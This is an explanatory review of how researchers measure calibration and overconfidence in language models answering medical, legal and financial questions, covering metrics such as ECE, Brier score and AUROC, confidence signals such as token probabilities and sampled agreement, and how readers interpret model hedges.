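# Overconfidence and miscalibration of language models on uncertain medical, legal and financial questions

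## What it means for confidence to match accuracy

Calibration is the match between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is well calibrated at 80% if it rains on 80% of the days for which it gave an 80% chance of rain. The same standard applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people now ask about drug doses, tenancy disputes and pensions. A model's answer also gives the reader some indication of how far to trust it, perhaps through a percentage, perhaps only through a confident tone. A model is miscalibrated when the confidence it expresses is higher or lower than its accuracy, and overconfident when it is higher.

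Most of the tools for studying whether confidence matches accuracy are older than chatbots. In 1950, Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts, which meteorologists later refined. Psychologists have compared people's confidence with their scores on general-knowledge questions since the 1970s. Research on language models borrows from both meteorology and psychology. Medicine has the most studies of language models, followed by law and then finance.

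### A hundred legal answers

In this literature, confidence is the probability that a model attaches to a particular answer being right. Researchers can ask the model to give it in words or numbers (stated confidence) or use the probability that its output layer assigns to the answer's text (token probability), and the two can differ. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, distinguish confidence in one answer from uncertainty, which they treat as a property of the question, namely the spread of a model's possible answers. A model can spread its probability widely over possible answers and still attach high confidence to the one it gives.

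Suppose a model answers 100 legal questions, each with a known right answer. It attaches 95% to 60 of its answers, and 48 of those are right. It attaches 70% to the other 40, and 28 of those are right. Its accuracy is 76%. Its mean confidence is (60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.70) / 100, or 85%. Overconfidence is the difference:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} = 0.85 - 0.76 = 0.09$$

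A negative result would mean underconfidence. (Psychologists also use the word for believing oneself better than other people and for excessive precision in one's beliefs, two senses that Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, separate from overestimating one's own performance.)

Calibration asks for more than a difference of zero. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

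$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q$$

which has to hold at every level *q* that the model uses. The legal model meets it at 70%, where 28 of 40 answers are right. At 95% it fails, since only 80% of those answers are right. On a calibration plot, with confidence along the horizontal axis and accuracy up the vertical one, the model has one point on the diagonal and another 15 points below it.

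Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the plot into a single number. The analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with weights for the number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. For the legal model, ECE is 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.70| = 0.09. This equals the model's overconfidence only because neither group of answers is underconfident. If 34 of the 40 answers given at 70% confidence had been right, the model would have been 15 points overconfident in one group and 15 points underconfident in the other. Its overall overconfidence would have fallen to 3 points, while ECE would have risen to 0.15.

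ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In that altered case, putting all 100 answers into one wide bin would make the two errors cancel and give an ECE of 0.03. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of models in African languages and English, warns that bins of equal width give biased estimates when confidence clusters in a narrow range or samples are small. Both conditions are common with language models. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.04 by chance on a test of this size and split, so a difference of a few hundredths on 100 questions means very little.

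The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c* in each answer and the outcome *z*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2$$

A right answer given with 95% confidence scores 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.9025, where lower is better. The average over the 100 legal answers is 0.1935. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right, its expected score at confidence *c* is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)². This is lowest when *c* equals *p*, so the score rewards honest confidence.

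### Calibration and discrimination

A lawyer deciding which answers to check also needs confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a property called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the chance of winning a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half a win. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

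The legal model has 76 right answers and 24 wrong ones, which makes 1,824 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 576 pairs, the right answer has 95% confidence and the wrong one 70%. Another 912 are ties, which each count as half. The AUROC is (576 + 456) / 1,824, or about 0.57, which is barely better than chance.

Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely, as three variations on the same 76 right and 24 wrong answers show.

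| How the model assigns confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% to 60 answers (48 right), 70% to 40 (28 right) | 9 points | 0.09 | 0.194 | 0.57 |
| The same, with every 95% changed to 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.57 |
| 76% to every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.50 |
| 30% to each right answer, 20% to each wrong one | −48 points | 0.58 | 0.382 | 1.00 |

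Relabelling 95% as 80% fixes calibration without changing discrimination, because the answers stay in the same order. A model that gives every answer 76% confidence is perfectly calibrated on this test, but its confidence scores are useless for choosing which answers to check. The model in the last row is badly calibrated, yet a reviewer could find every mistake by reading the 24 answers at 20%. With the original model, a lawyer who has time for 40 answers and picks those at 70% finds 12 of the 24 errors, compared with nine or ten if the 40 were picked at random.

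It may look odd that the constant 76% also beats the original model on the Brier score. Meteorologists explain this by splitting the score into parts, which Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, apply to language models:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each bin is from overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers. For the legal model, the sum is 0.0135 − 0.0024 + 0.1824. The little information in its confidence lowers the sum by 0.0024, but its overconfidence at 95% raises the sum by more than five times as much.

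Ghosh and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice, though only with small models (Qwen2.5, at most 7 billion parameters) on trivia and mathematics. On 842 questions, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). After adjustment, stated confidence mostly stayed near the average accuracy, which kept its ECE low but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

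An estimator can also achieve a high AUROC without evaluating the answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulation in which an estimator that uses only the difficulty of each question reaches a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. Its scores would still help a clinic decide which questions to send to a specialist, but they could not help anyone choose between two conflicting answers to the same question.

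### High-confidence errors

A high-confidence error is a wrong answer at or above some threshold of confidence. With the threshold at 90%, the legal model makes 12. One can report this as 12% of all answers, as 20% of the 60 confident answers, or as 50% of the 24 errors, and published studies use all three. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) takes all cases as the base:

$$\text{high-confidence error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers with confidence at least 9 out of 10}}{\text{all cases}}$$

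In that audit, ChatGPT's rate was 6.7% and Meta AI's was 31.7%. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) reports that 91.1% of fabricated citations came with confidence of 0.8 or more. That figure is a percentage of errors, while the audit's rates have a different base, so comparing them doesn't show which models are more dangerous.

A single study can yield both kinds of number. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), models answered simulated patients' questions about radiology reports and rated their own confidence from 1 to 10. For GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 16.1% of the answers rated 8 or above were inadequate, while 93.8% of the clinically significant errors were rated 8 or above. The first figure measures how often a confident answer fails, and the second measures the share of these errors that a confidence filter would let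 through. The first is low because the model is accurate, but the second is high because the model rates nearly every answer 8 or above, whether right or wrong.

All these measures are also affected by accuracy. If two models attach 95% confidence to every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.25 even though they express the same confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between differences in ECE and differences in accuracy across pairs of models. When the comparison controlled for accuracy, for instance by using only questions that both models got right or both got wrong, the model that had looked better calibrated often no longer did. A newer model that appears better calibrated may therefore only be making fewer mistakes.

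The other problem is errors in the answer key, which can cause a correct, confident answer to be counted as a confident error. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that fixing such mistakes, including a match that rejected "Hazell" for "James Hazell", raised measured accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for Anthropic's Sonnet. Those gains are a large share of a typical overconfidence figure. The risk is presumably greater in law and medicine, where a new statute or guideline can make an answer key outdated.

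### Three sources of uncertainty

A model can reasonably be 60% confident for different reasons. Machine-learning researchers usually distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and shrinks with more information, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which lies in the data or the world and remains after more training. For professional questions, it helps to treat cases where the asker has left something out separately, because a follow-up question can often resolve the ambiguity. Liu and colleagues classify such underspecified prompts as aleatoric, because even a perfect model could not resolve the ambiguity from the prompt alone.

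| | Clinical | Legal | Financial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model lacks the knowledge | The dose of a rarely used drug in kidney failure, printed on its label | The filing deadline for a claim under a small jurisdiction's statute | A company's revenue in a past annual report |
| The question lacks a needed fact | Whether a patient may take ibuprofen, with no word on kidney function or other drugs | Whether a landlord may end a lease, with no country or contract terms | Whether to repay a mortgage early, with no interest rate or repayment fee |
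| The matter is open or still in the future | Whether a treatment works when good trials conflict, or whether a tumour will return | How a court will read a clause on which appeal courts disagree | Where interest rates will stand in a year |

A model should look up facts it doesn't know and ask the user for details missing from the question. When the matter is unsettled or depends on future events, neither helps much, and the model should give a probability or explain the disagreement. Readers can't tell from a bare 60% which of these cases applies, so even a well-calibrated number can leave them with no idea what to do next.

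Sources of uncertainty also differ in how anyone could check a model's stated confidence. A reader can check a drug dose against the label now. Forecasters can score a prediction of next year's interest rates only once the rates are known. Competent experts may never resolve a dispute, and what a model's confidence should match in that case is a separate problem.

### The hard-easy effect

Future events are useful for research because their true probability is sometimes on record. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used this advantage in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study of 11 now-superseded models from 2024 and 2025. Five of the six question sets were conventional: true-or-false trivia, science questions, SAT reading comprehension, logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and a set in which the model judged ready-made answers,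 about half of them false. Across all six sets, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

The average hides differences between question types. Most models were underconfident on the science and reading questions, where they did well. OpenAI's o3 got 98% of the reading questions right with a mean confidence of 76%. On the logic puzzles, the larger Llama 3.1 model was right 38% of the time with a mean confidence of 90%. Only 86 puzzles remained after data cleaning, so the puzzle figures are imprecise. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence grows as questions get harder and turns into underconfidence when they are easy.

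Logic puzzles and reading passages differ in much besides difficulty, however. Michael and colleagues therefore built a sixth set, LifeEval, in which nothing changes except the numbers. The model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. No one knows when a particular man of 25 will die, but the life tables of the US Social Security Administration give the odds. For a guess *k* and a margin of *r* years, the true probability of success is

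$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

where *S_i* is the chance that a person of that sex who has reached the stated age lives to age *i*, and *q_i* is the chance of dying at age *i* once there. The tables also yield the best possible guess and its probability. One minus that probability is the difficulty of the question, a measure that owes nothing to anyone's opinion of what is hard.

With a one-year margin, the hardest condition, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but their true probability of being right was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, their mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the wider margin, but by only 46 percentage points, while the true probability rose by 82.

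Michael and colleagues also compared five models marketed as "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with six ordinary chat models. The two groups guessed ages almost equally well. On average, the reasoning models' guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right and the chat models' guesses 52.8%, both close to the 56.8% that a perfect guesser would reach. But the reasoning models were much better calibrated. Their ECE averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and their confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48. Yang and colleagues' objection largely doesn't apply to this comparison, because the two groups were almost equally accurate.

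The paper also measured how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty. The slope would be 1 if accuracy fell in step with difficulty and confidence did not change. It was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

The contrast warrants caution, partly because some models may have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model read the written reasoning, and it found strong signs of specific table values in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and in none of Haiku's. A model that can recall the odds should be calibrated about them, but it may not be calibrated on questions without such a table. The hard-easy effect and the gap between the groups both persisted among the responses with no such signs, but three of the reasoning models had fewer than 50 responses each left in that comparison. Outside LifeEval, reasoning models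 are not consistently better calibrated. Claude Sonnet 4, which the study counts as a reasoning model, had the worst ECE of all (0.45) at judging ready-made answers, with a mean confidence of 96% when 52% were correct.

Models also respond weakly to difficulty in other studies. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward that penalized miscalibration. Even after this training, its accuracy fell by 39.1% between an easier and a harder mathematics test, while its mean confidence fell by only 9.7%. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models could identify the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the other tasks were barely related to their success.

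### Is the effect a statistical artefact?

Psychologists argued for decades over whether the hard-easy effect in people reflects biased thinking, and the sceptics had a strong case. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) describes several ways the effect can arise without such bias.

One is luck. Suppose the legal model answers two more batches of 100 equally difficult questions, with a mean confidence of 85% on each, and by chance gets 80 right in one and 72 in the other. The batch with 72 right looks harder and also shows more overconfidence, 13 points against 5, because accuracy is used both to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy. Another is that the confidence scale has ends, so random error can only lower a judgement of 100% and can only raise one at the bottom of the scale. The last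 is regression to the mean. If confidence tracks accuracy imperfectly, confidence on the topics with the lowest accuracy will tend to be less extreme than the accuracy, and therefore too high. When Juslin and colleagues corrected for luck and for the ends of the scale in studies of two-choice questions, the effect nearly vanished.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, gave the exact condition. Let *d* be the proportion correct on a test and *f* the mean confidence. The effect appears across a series of tests if and only if

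$$\text{sd}(f)\cdot\text{corr}(d, f) < \text{sd}(d)$$

The effect is therefore guaranteed whenever mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does, which is nearly always the case. Merkle showed that even a judge with perfect calibration on every item will normally display it, so its presence alone cannot support one theory of confidence over another. The same is true of the finding in *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) that weaker models are overconfident on programming questions while stronger ones are calibrated or underconfident. Any group of models whose confidence varies less than their accuracy would show this pattern.

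Part of this criticism does not apply to LifeEval. Its scores are exact probabilities taken from the tables, so there are no lucky or unlucky batches, and the margin sets the difficulty before any model answers. The end of the scale may still inflate the result for the one-year margin, where the true probability is near 10% and errors have more room above it than below. Regression also remains a possible explanation, and Michael and colleagues accept it as the simplest one, with confidence as a noisy signal that responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. But every model answered the same questions on the same scale, and their slopes ranged from 0.05 to nearly 1, so the test's design alone cannot explain the spread.

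Whether an answer of 34% instead of 10% comes from bias or noise hardly matters to someone relying on it, but the dispute matters a great deal to someone reading a study, because measured overconfidence depends as much on the questions as on the model. The 11 models that were 9 points overconfident overall were about 25 points overconfident on the one-year margin and 11 points underconfident on the 20-year margin.

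## Four ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers judge a model's confidence by its stated confidence, its token probabilities, its agreement (how often it gives the same answer when they repeat the question) and its tone (how sure its wording sounds). A model can be overconfident by one of these signals and not by another.

Take an invented case. A woman who is 38 weeks pregnant has a simple bladder infection, and a model has to choose between nitrofurantoin (A), cefalexin (B), ciprofloxacin (C) and doxycycline (D). It picks nitrofurantoin, a common choice earlier in pregnancy. The right answer is cefalexin, because nitrofurantoin taken near term can damage the newborn's red blood cells. The model's confidence in its wrong answer might look like this:

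| Signal | How one obtains it | Result for nitrofurantoin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a percentage along with the answer | 85% |
| Token probability | Read the probability of the letter A | 59% |
| Agreement | Ask ten times and count | 7 of 10, or 70% |
| Tone | Read the explanation | "Clearly the safest option", which sounds close to certain |

A doctor who saw only the explanation would probably prescribe the drug, while one who saw the token probability would probably look it up first.

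### Asking for a number

A model writes a confidence percentage the way it writes any other text, by predicting what comes next. The number need not match the probabilities behind the answer, and in practice it tends to be high and round. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) asked nine models for an answer letter and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The ratings came in multiples of 5 and were nearly always above 80. A typical rating was 90 for the larger Llama 3.1 model and 100 for GPT-3.5.

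How a model is asked for its confidence also affects calibration. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) first had models answer a question and rate their confidence in the same reply. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.485 on expert-level chemistry questions with this method. They then showed it ten questions at a time and asked only how many it could answer correctly, collecting the answers in a separate prompt. ECE fell to 0.161, although accuracy barely changed.

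The separate prompt mainly lowered confidence, which doesn't help when confidence is already about right. On college biology, where Claude 3 Sonnet got nearly 90% of the questions right, the prompt raised ECE from 0.042 to 0.171. Readers also can't use a single estimate for ten questions to decide which of the ten answers to check.

Xu and colleagues also found that models gave higher confidence when asked to play an expert than when asked to play a layperson, although their accuracy was similar in both roles. A developer who opens a medical chatbot's instructions with "You are an experienced physician" may therefore be raising its stated confidence without improving its accuracy.

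### Reading the probability of an answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher takes the scores at the point where the letter is due and keeps only those for the options. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, use the standard formula, called the softmax:

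$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} e^{z_j}}$$

Here *z_k* is the score of option *k*. If the scores for the four antibiotics are 4.0, 3.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the probabilities are 59%, 36%, 3% and 2%. The model answers A, and its confidence is 59%. The percentage and the explanation both leave out the 36% on cefalexin.

Free-text answers have no option letters whose probabilities can be compared. One substitute is the average probability of the tokens in the answer, but this partly measures how predictable the phrasing is. Another is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability the model assigns to "true". Researchers call this P(True).

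Terranova and colleagues compared all four signals in 23 versions of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on general-knowledge questions in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement, hedges and stated percentages. But the ranking depended on the format. When the model had to produce a hedged answer along with the letter, the ECE of the letter's probability rose from 0.11 to 0.28. When the models answered freely, without options, average token probability had an ECE of 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.49 for hedges.

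### Token probability on medical exams

Bentegeac and colleagues ran the main medical comparison of token probability with stated confidence. They gave nine models 2,522 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, along with question sets from China, Taiwan, France and India. The tests ran between May and December 2024, and newer models have since replaced all nine. The prompt allowed only a letter and a rating, so the models couldn't reason in writing before answering.

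Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better in every model. The table shows five of the nine models. The researchers chose each cut-off to separate right from wrong answers as well as possible on these same questions, so the figures in the last two columns are somewhat better than they would be on new questions.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Cut-off for token probability | Right above cut-off | Right below cut-off |
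| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 100% (rounded) | 98% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 100% (rounded) | 94% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 99% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 98% | 73% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 92% | 82% | 45% |

The cut-offs are very high. Llama's answers with a token probability below 99% were right only 59% of the time, so even 97% was a reason for doubt. Token probability ranked answers well, but it wasn't a reliable estimate of the chance that an answer was right.

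The advantage looks smaller for the best model when measured by Brier score. GPT-4o scored 0.09 with token probability and 0.10 with stated confidence. Because it was right 89% of the time, attaching 89% to every answer would also have scored about 0.10, so its stated confidence was about as informative as its average accuracy. The worst scores were 0.35 for token probability, from the smaller Gemma 2 model, and 0.42 for stated confidence, from Phi-3-Mini. Both are worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster with no information would get by saying 50% every time.

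Token probability kept its advantage in the other question sets, but the advantage could be slight in small models. On the questions from mainland China, token probability had an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for the smaller Llama model.

### When the model reasons first

Most leading models are now reasoning models, which changes what the probability of the final letter means. Suppose the model in the antibiotic example first writes "Nitrofurantoin is the usual choice in pregnancy, so the answer is". The next token will be A with a probability near 100%, because it only has to be consistent with the text before it. Any doubt came earlier, where the reasoning could have mentioned that the patient was close to term.

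*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the preceding words can fully justify an extremely high probability for a "yes". *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that uncertainty in an early step can affect later ones even when the next token looks certain. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) provides experimental support. Models grew more confident in their chosen option when they reasoned before answering, and the increase was larger when the option was wrong. For most models, reasoning made calibration worse by adding confident errors.

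One remedy is to use the token probabilities of the whole reasoning text. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested this on mathematics questions and found a lower ECE than with the answer's tokens alone for every combination of model and dataset, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. The differences in probability between right and wrong solutions were small at any one point but added up over the text. This may not carry over to clinical or legal reasoning, where a fluent argument from an outdated guideline could have high probabilities throughout.

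It also matters when one asks the model for its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, when the model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the question, from confidence after reasoning, when it can estimate whether the particular answer it reached is right.

### Which commercial models reveal token probabilities

Users of commercial models often can't get token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to exclude Claude and Gemini because neither provided them at the time. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of its guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the token probability field as always empty.

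OpenAI's models vary in whether they supply token probabilities. GPT-5.2 does so only with its reasoning effort set to "none", according to documentation quoted in a post on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists that setting as the default. Developers can expect other models in the GPT-5 series to return an error message that reasoning models do not support the feature, according to another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Google's service rejected a similar request for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a user reports in *Get logprobs at output token level*.

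The OpenAI and Google threads are about older models, and companies change these settings between versions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, don't have this restriction. Researchers can also study their internal activations, from which the model computes its output, for example to recover how strong the evidence for a medical claim is.

### Asking again and counting

Agreement needs no access to the model's internals. The researcher asks the same question several times, with the model's randomness setting above zero so that answers can differ, and takes the share of the most common answer:

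$$c = \frac{\max_k n_k}{N}$$

Here *n_k* is the number of times option *k* came up in *N* runs. For the antibiotic question, *c* is 7/10. This share ignores how the other answers are spread. Entropy takes the spread into account, and Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, rescale it so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means that all *K* options came up equally often:

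$$R = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 K}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where *p_k* is the share of runs that gave option *k*. If the other three answers were all cefalexin, *R* is 0.56. If they were one each of cefalexin, ciprofloxacin and doxycycline, *R* drops to 0.32, while the majority share stays at 70%.

When the sampled answers are free text, someone first has to decide which ones mean the same thing. "Nitrofurantoin for a week" and "a course of Macrobid" share almost no words, but Macrobid is a brand of nitrofurantoin. A method called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, usually with a second model that checks whether two answers imply each other, and then computes the entropy over the groups. Without the grouping, a model that phrases one answer in ten ways would look as uncertain as one that gives ten different answers.

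Han and colleagues tested agreement on 94 ultrasound cases from a Korean teaching website, asking four models each question 20 times. The best signal differed by model. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of replies giving the most common answer had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the confidence stated in the first reply. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, stated confidence was slightly better (0.71 against 0.67), and for GPT-5 the two were about equal (0.72 and 0.74). With so few cases, only the gap for Gemini is large enough to take seriously. Multiplying each option's share by the average confidence stated for it gave the best score for three of the four models.

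Agreement across runs is a poor guide to whether an answer is right when a model makes the same mistake every time. GPT-4o repeated itself about as consistently as Gemini 3 Pro, but its majority answer was right in 47% of cases and Gemini's in 72%. GPT-4o's agreement had an AUROC of 0.58, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. A model that has learned an outdated dosing rule will presumably apply it in all 20 runs. Legal researchers use the same kind of count, which they call stability, to study models' answers on court decisions on which the judges disagreed.

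The other drawback is that 20 runs of a reasoning model take about 20 times as long and cost about 20 times as much as one.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

To build a chatbot, developers train a base model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. When someone uses the chatbot, a chat template marks which messages come from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier research had found that tuned models are worse calibrated than base models, but it had tested tuned models only with the template, so either the tuning or the template could have caused the difference.

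In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effects of instruction tuning and the template. They tested six open-weight models in the base version, the tuned version without the template and the tuned version with it, using the token probabilities of all four options on general-knowledge questions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the template raised ECE to 0.22, so most of the increase came from tuning.

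To examine the template's role more closely, they then gave each tuned model a question with one of the four options filled in as the answer, and measured its confidence that this answer was right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 points with stated percentages and 26.8 points on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The paper's headline claim of "up to 26%" comes from the last figure.

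The gap varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 1.5 points in the larger Llama 3.1 model and 35 points in the larger Qwen3 model. In a check on GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the gaps were 8 to 22 points.

The direction of the effect is surprising because chatbots are known for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which would make a model more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that the model treats an answer in its own message as one it had good reason to give.

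The experiment doesn't fully isolate that explanation. For percentages, the prompts asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the wording changed along with the position. The design also inflates the benefit of moving the answer to the user's message, because three quarters of the filled-in answers were wrong and anything that lowers confidence on every answer will improve calibration. But the gap also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and questions without options, where it averaged between 8 and 20 points.

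Two studies disagree about how tuning affects stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning worsened its calibration, while Terranova and colleagues found that tuning generally improved it, perhaps because tuned models follow formatting instructions more reliably. Terranova and colleagues scored only the answers that models chose, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored every option, including wrong ones that a model would not normally choose. Both groups agree that tuning harms the calibration of token probabilities.

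### Turning hedges into probabilities

When people ask a chatbot about a rash or a lease, it usually expresses confidence in words rather than percentages, such as "this is likely eczema" or "your landlord clearly can't do that". To test whether such wording tracks accuracy, researchers have to convert it into numbers.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers rate, from 0 to 100, how confident thousands of model-written sentences sounded. They then trained a small language model to predict the ratings, so it can score any sentence. But people can disagree a lot about how confident a sentence sounds, and a single score doesn't show this. Tao and colleagues concede that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". They also discarded ratings far from the average, which made the workers appear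 to agree more than they did.

An alternative is to treat each phrase as a spread of probabilities. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, did this for the language of radiology reports, using a survey of how radiologists understand such phrases. They suggest, for example, that one could represent "maybe" by a bell-like curve centred on 50%, half of which lies between about 33% and 67%. An answer with that phrase then counts partly towards several confidence bins. The accuracy of bin *b* becomes

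$$\text{acc}(b) = \frac{\sum_i w_{ib}\, z_i}{\sum_i w_{ib}}$$

where *w_ib* is the share of the phrase's curve that falls in the bin and *z_i* is the outcome, as in the Brier score. When every phrase stands for a single number, this is the ordinary calculation.

The spread also depends on the language. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a sentence could express. In English, the two bounds were 23 points apart on average. Japanese speakers rated the most confident sentences lower than other speakers did, and Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least confident ones higher. A hedge that English readers understand correctly may therefore mislead other readers when it is translated.

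By default, models' wording contains little information about accuracy. Tao and colleagues gave models short factual questions and scored the tone of their answers. The AUROC was 0.50 for GPT-5, which is chance, and 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4. They then told the models to hedge when uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC rose to 0.82 and its ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but GPT-5's AUROC rose only to 0.53. GPT-5's stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.72 on the same questions, so the model had usable information about its accuracy that its wording didn't convey.

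### What readers infer

A trained converter's score only estimates what a reader will believe. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured readers' beliefs directly in experiments with 301 people in the United States. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. They were right only 50% to 63% of the time because the researchers chose questions across the full range of model confidence.

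With the models' normal explanations, token probability had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 or 0.60, not much better than guessing. Their estimates were also much worse calibrated than the token probabilities, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because readers trusted the answers too much. Most readers knew little about the subjects and could judge the answers only by the explanations.

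In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers gave their lowest estimates after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure". But they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, even though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when readers saw only the answer and a statement of confidence. Length alone might therefore make a chatbot's detailed explanation of a drug interaction more convincing.

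Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's token probability. They kept only the ratings where the two already matched, such as those for "I am not sure" on a low-probability answer. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting errors, though generally still less well calibrated than the model's own probabilities. Because this was a simulation from existing ratings, no participant had used a chatbot that hedged reliably. People who used one might learn to rely on its hedges more, which could make the effect larger.

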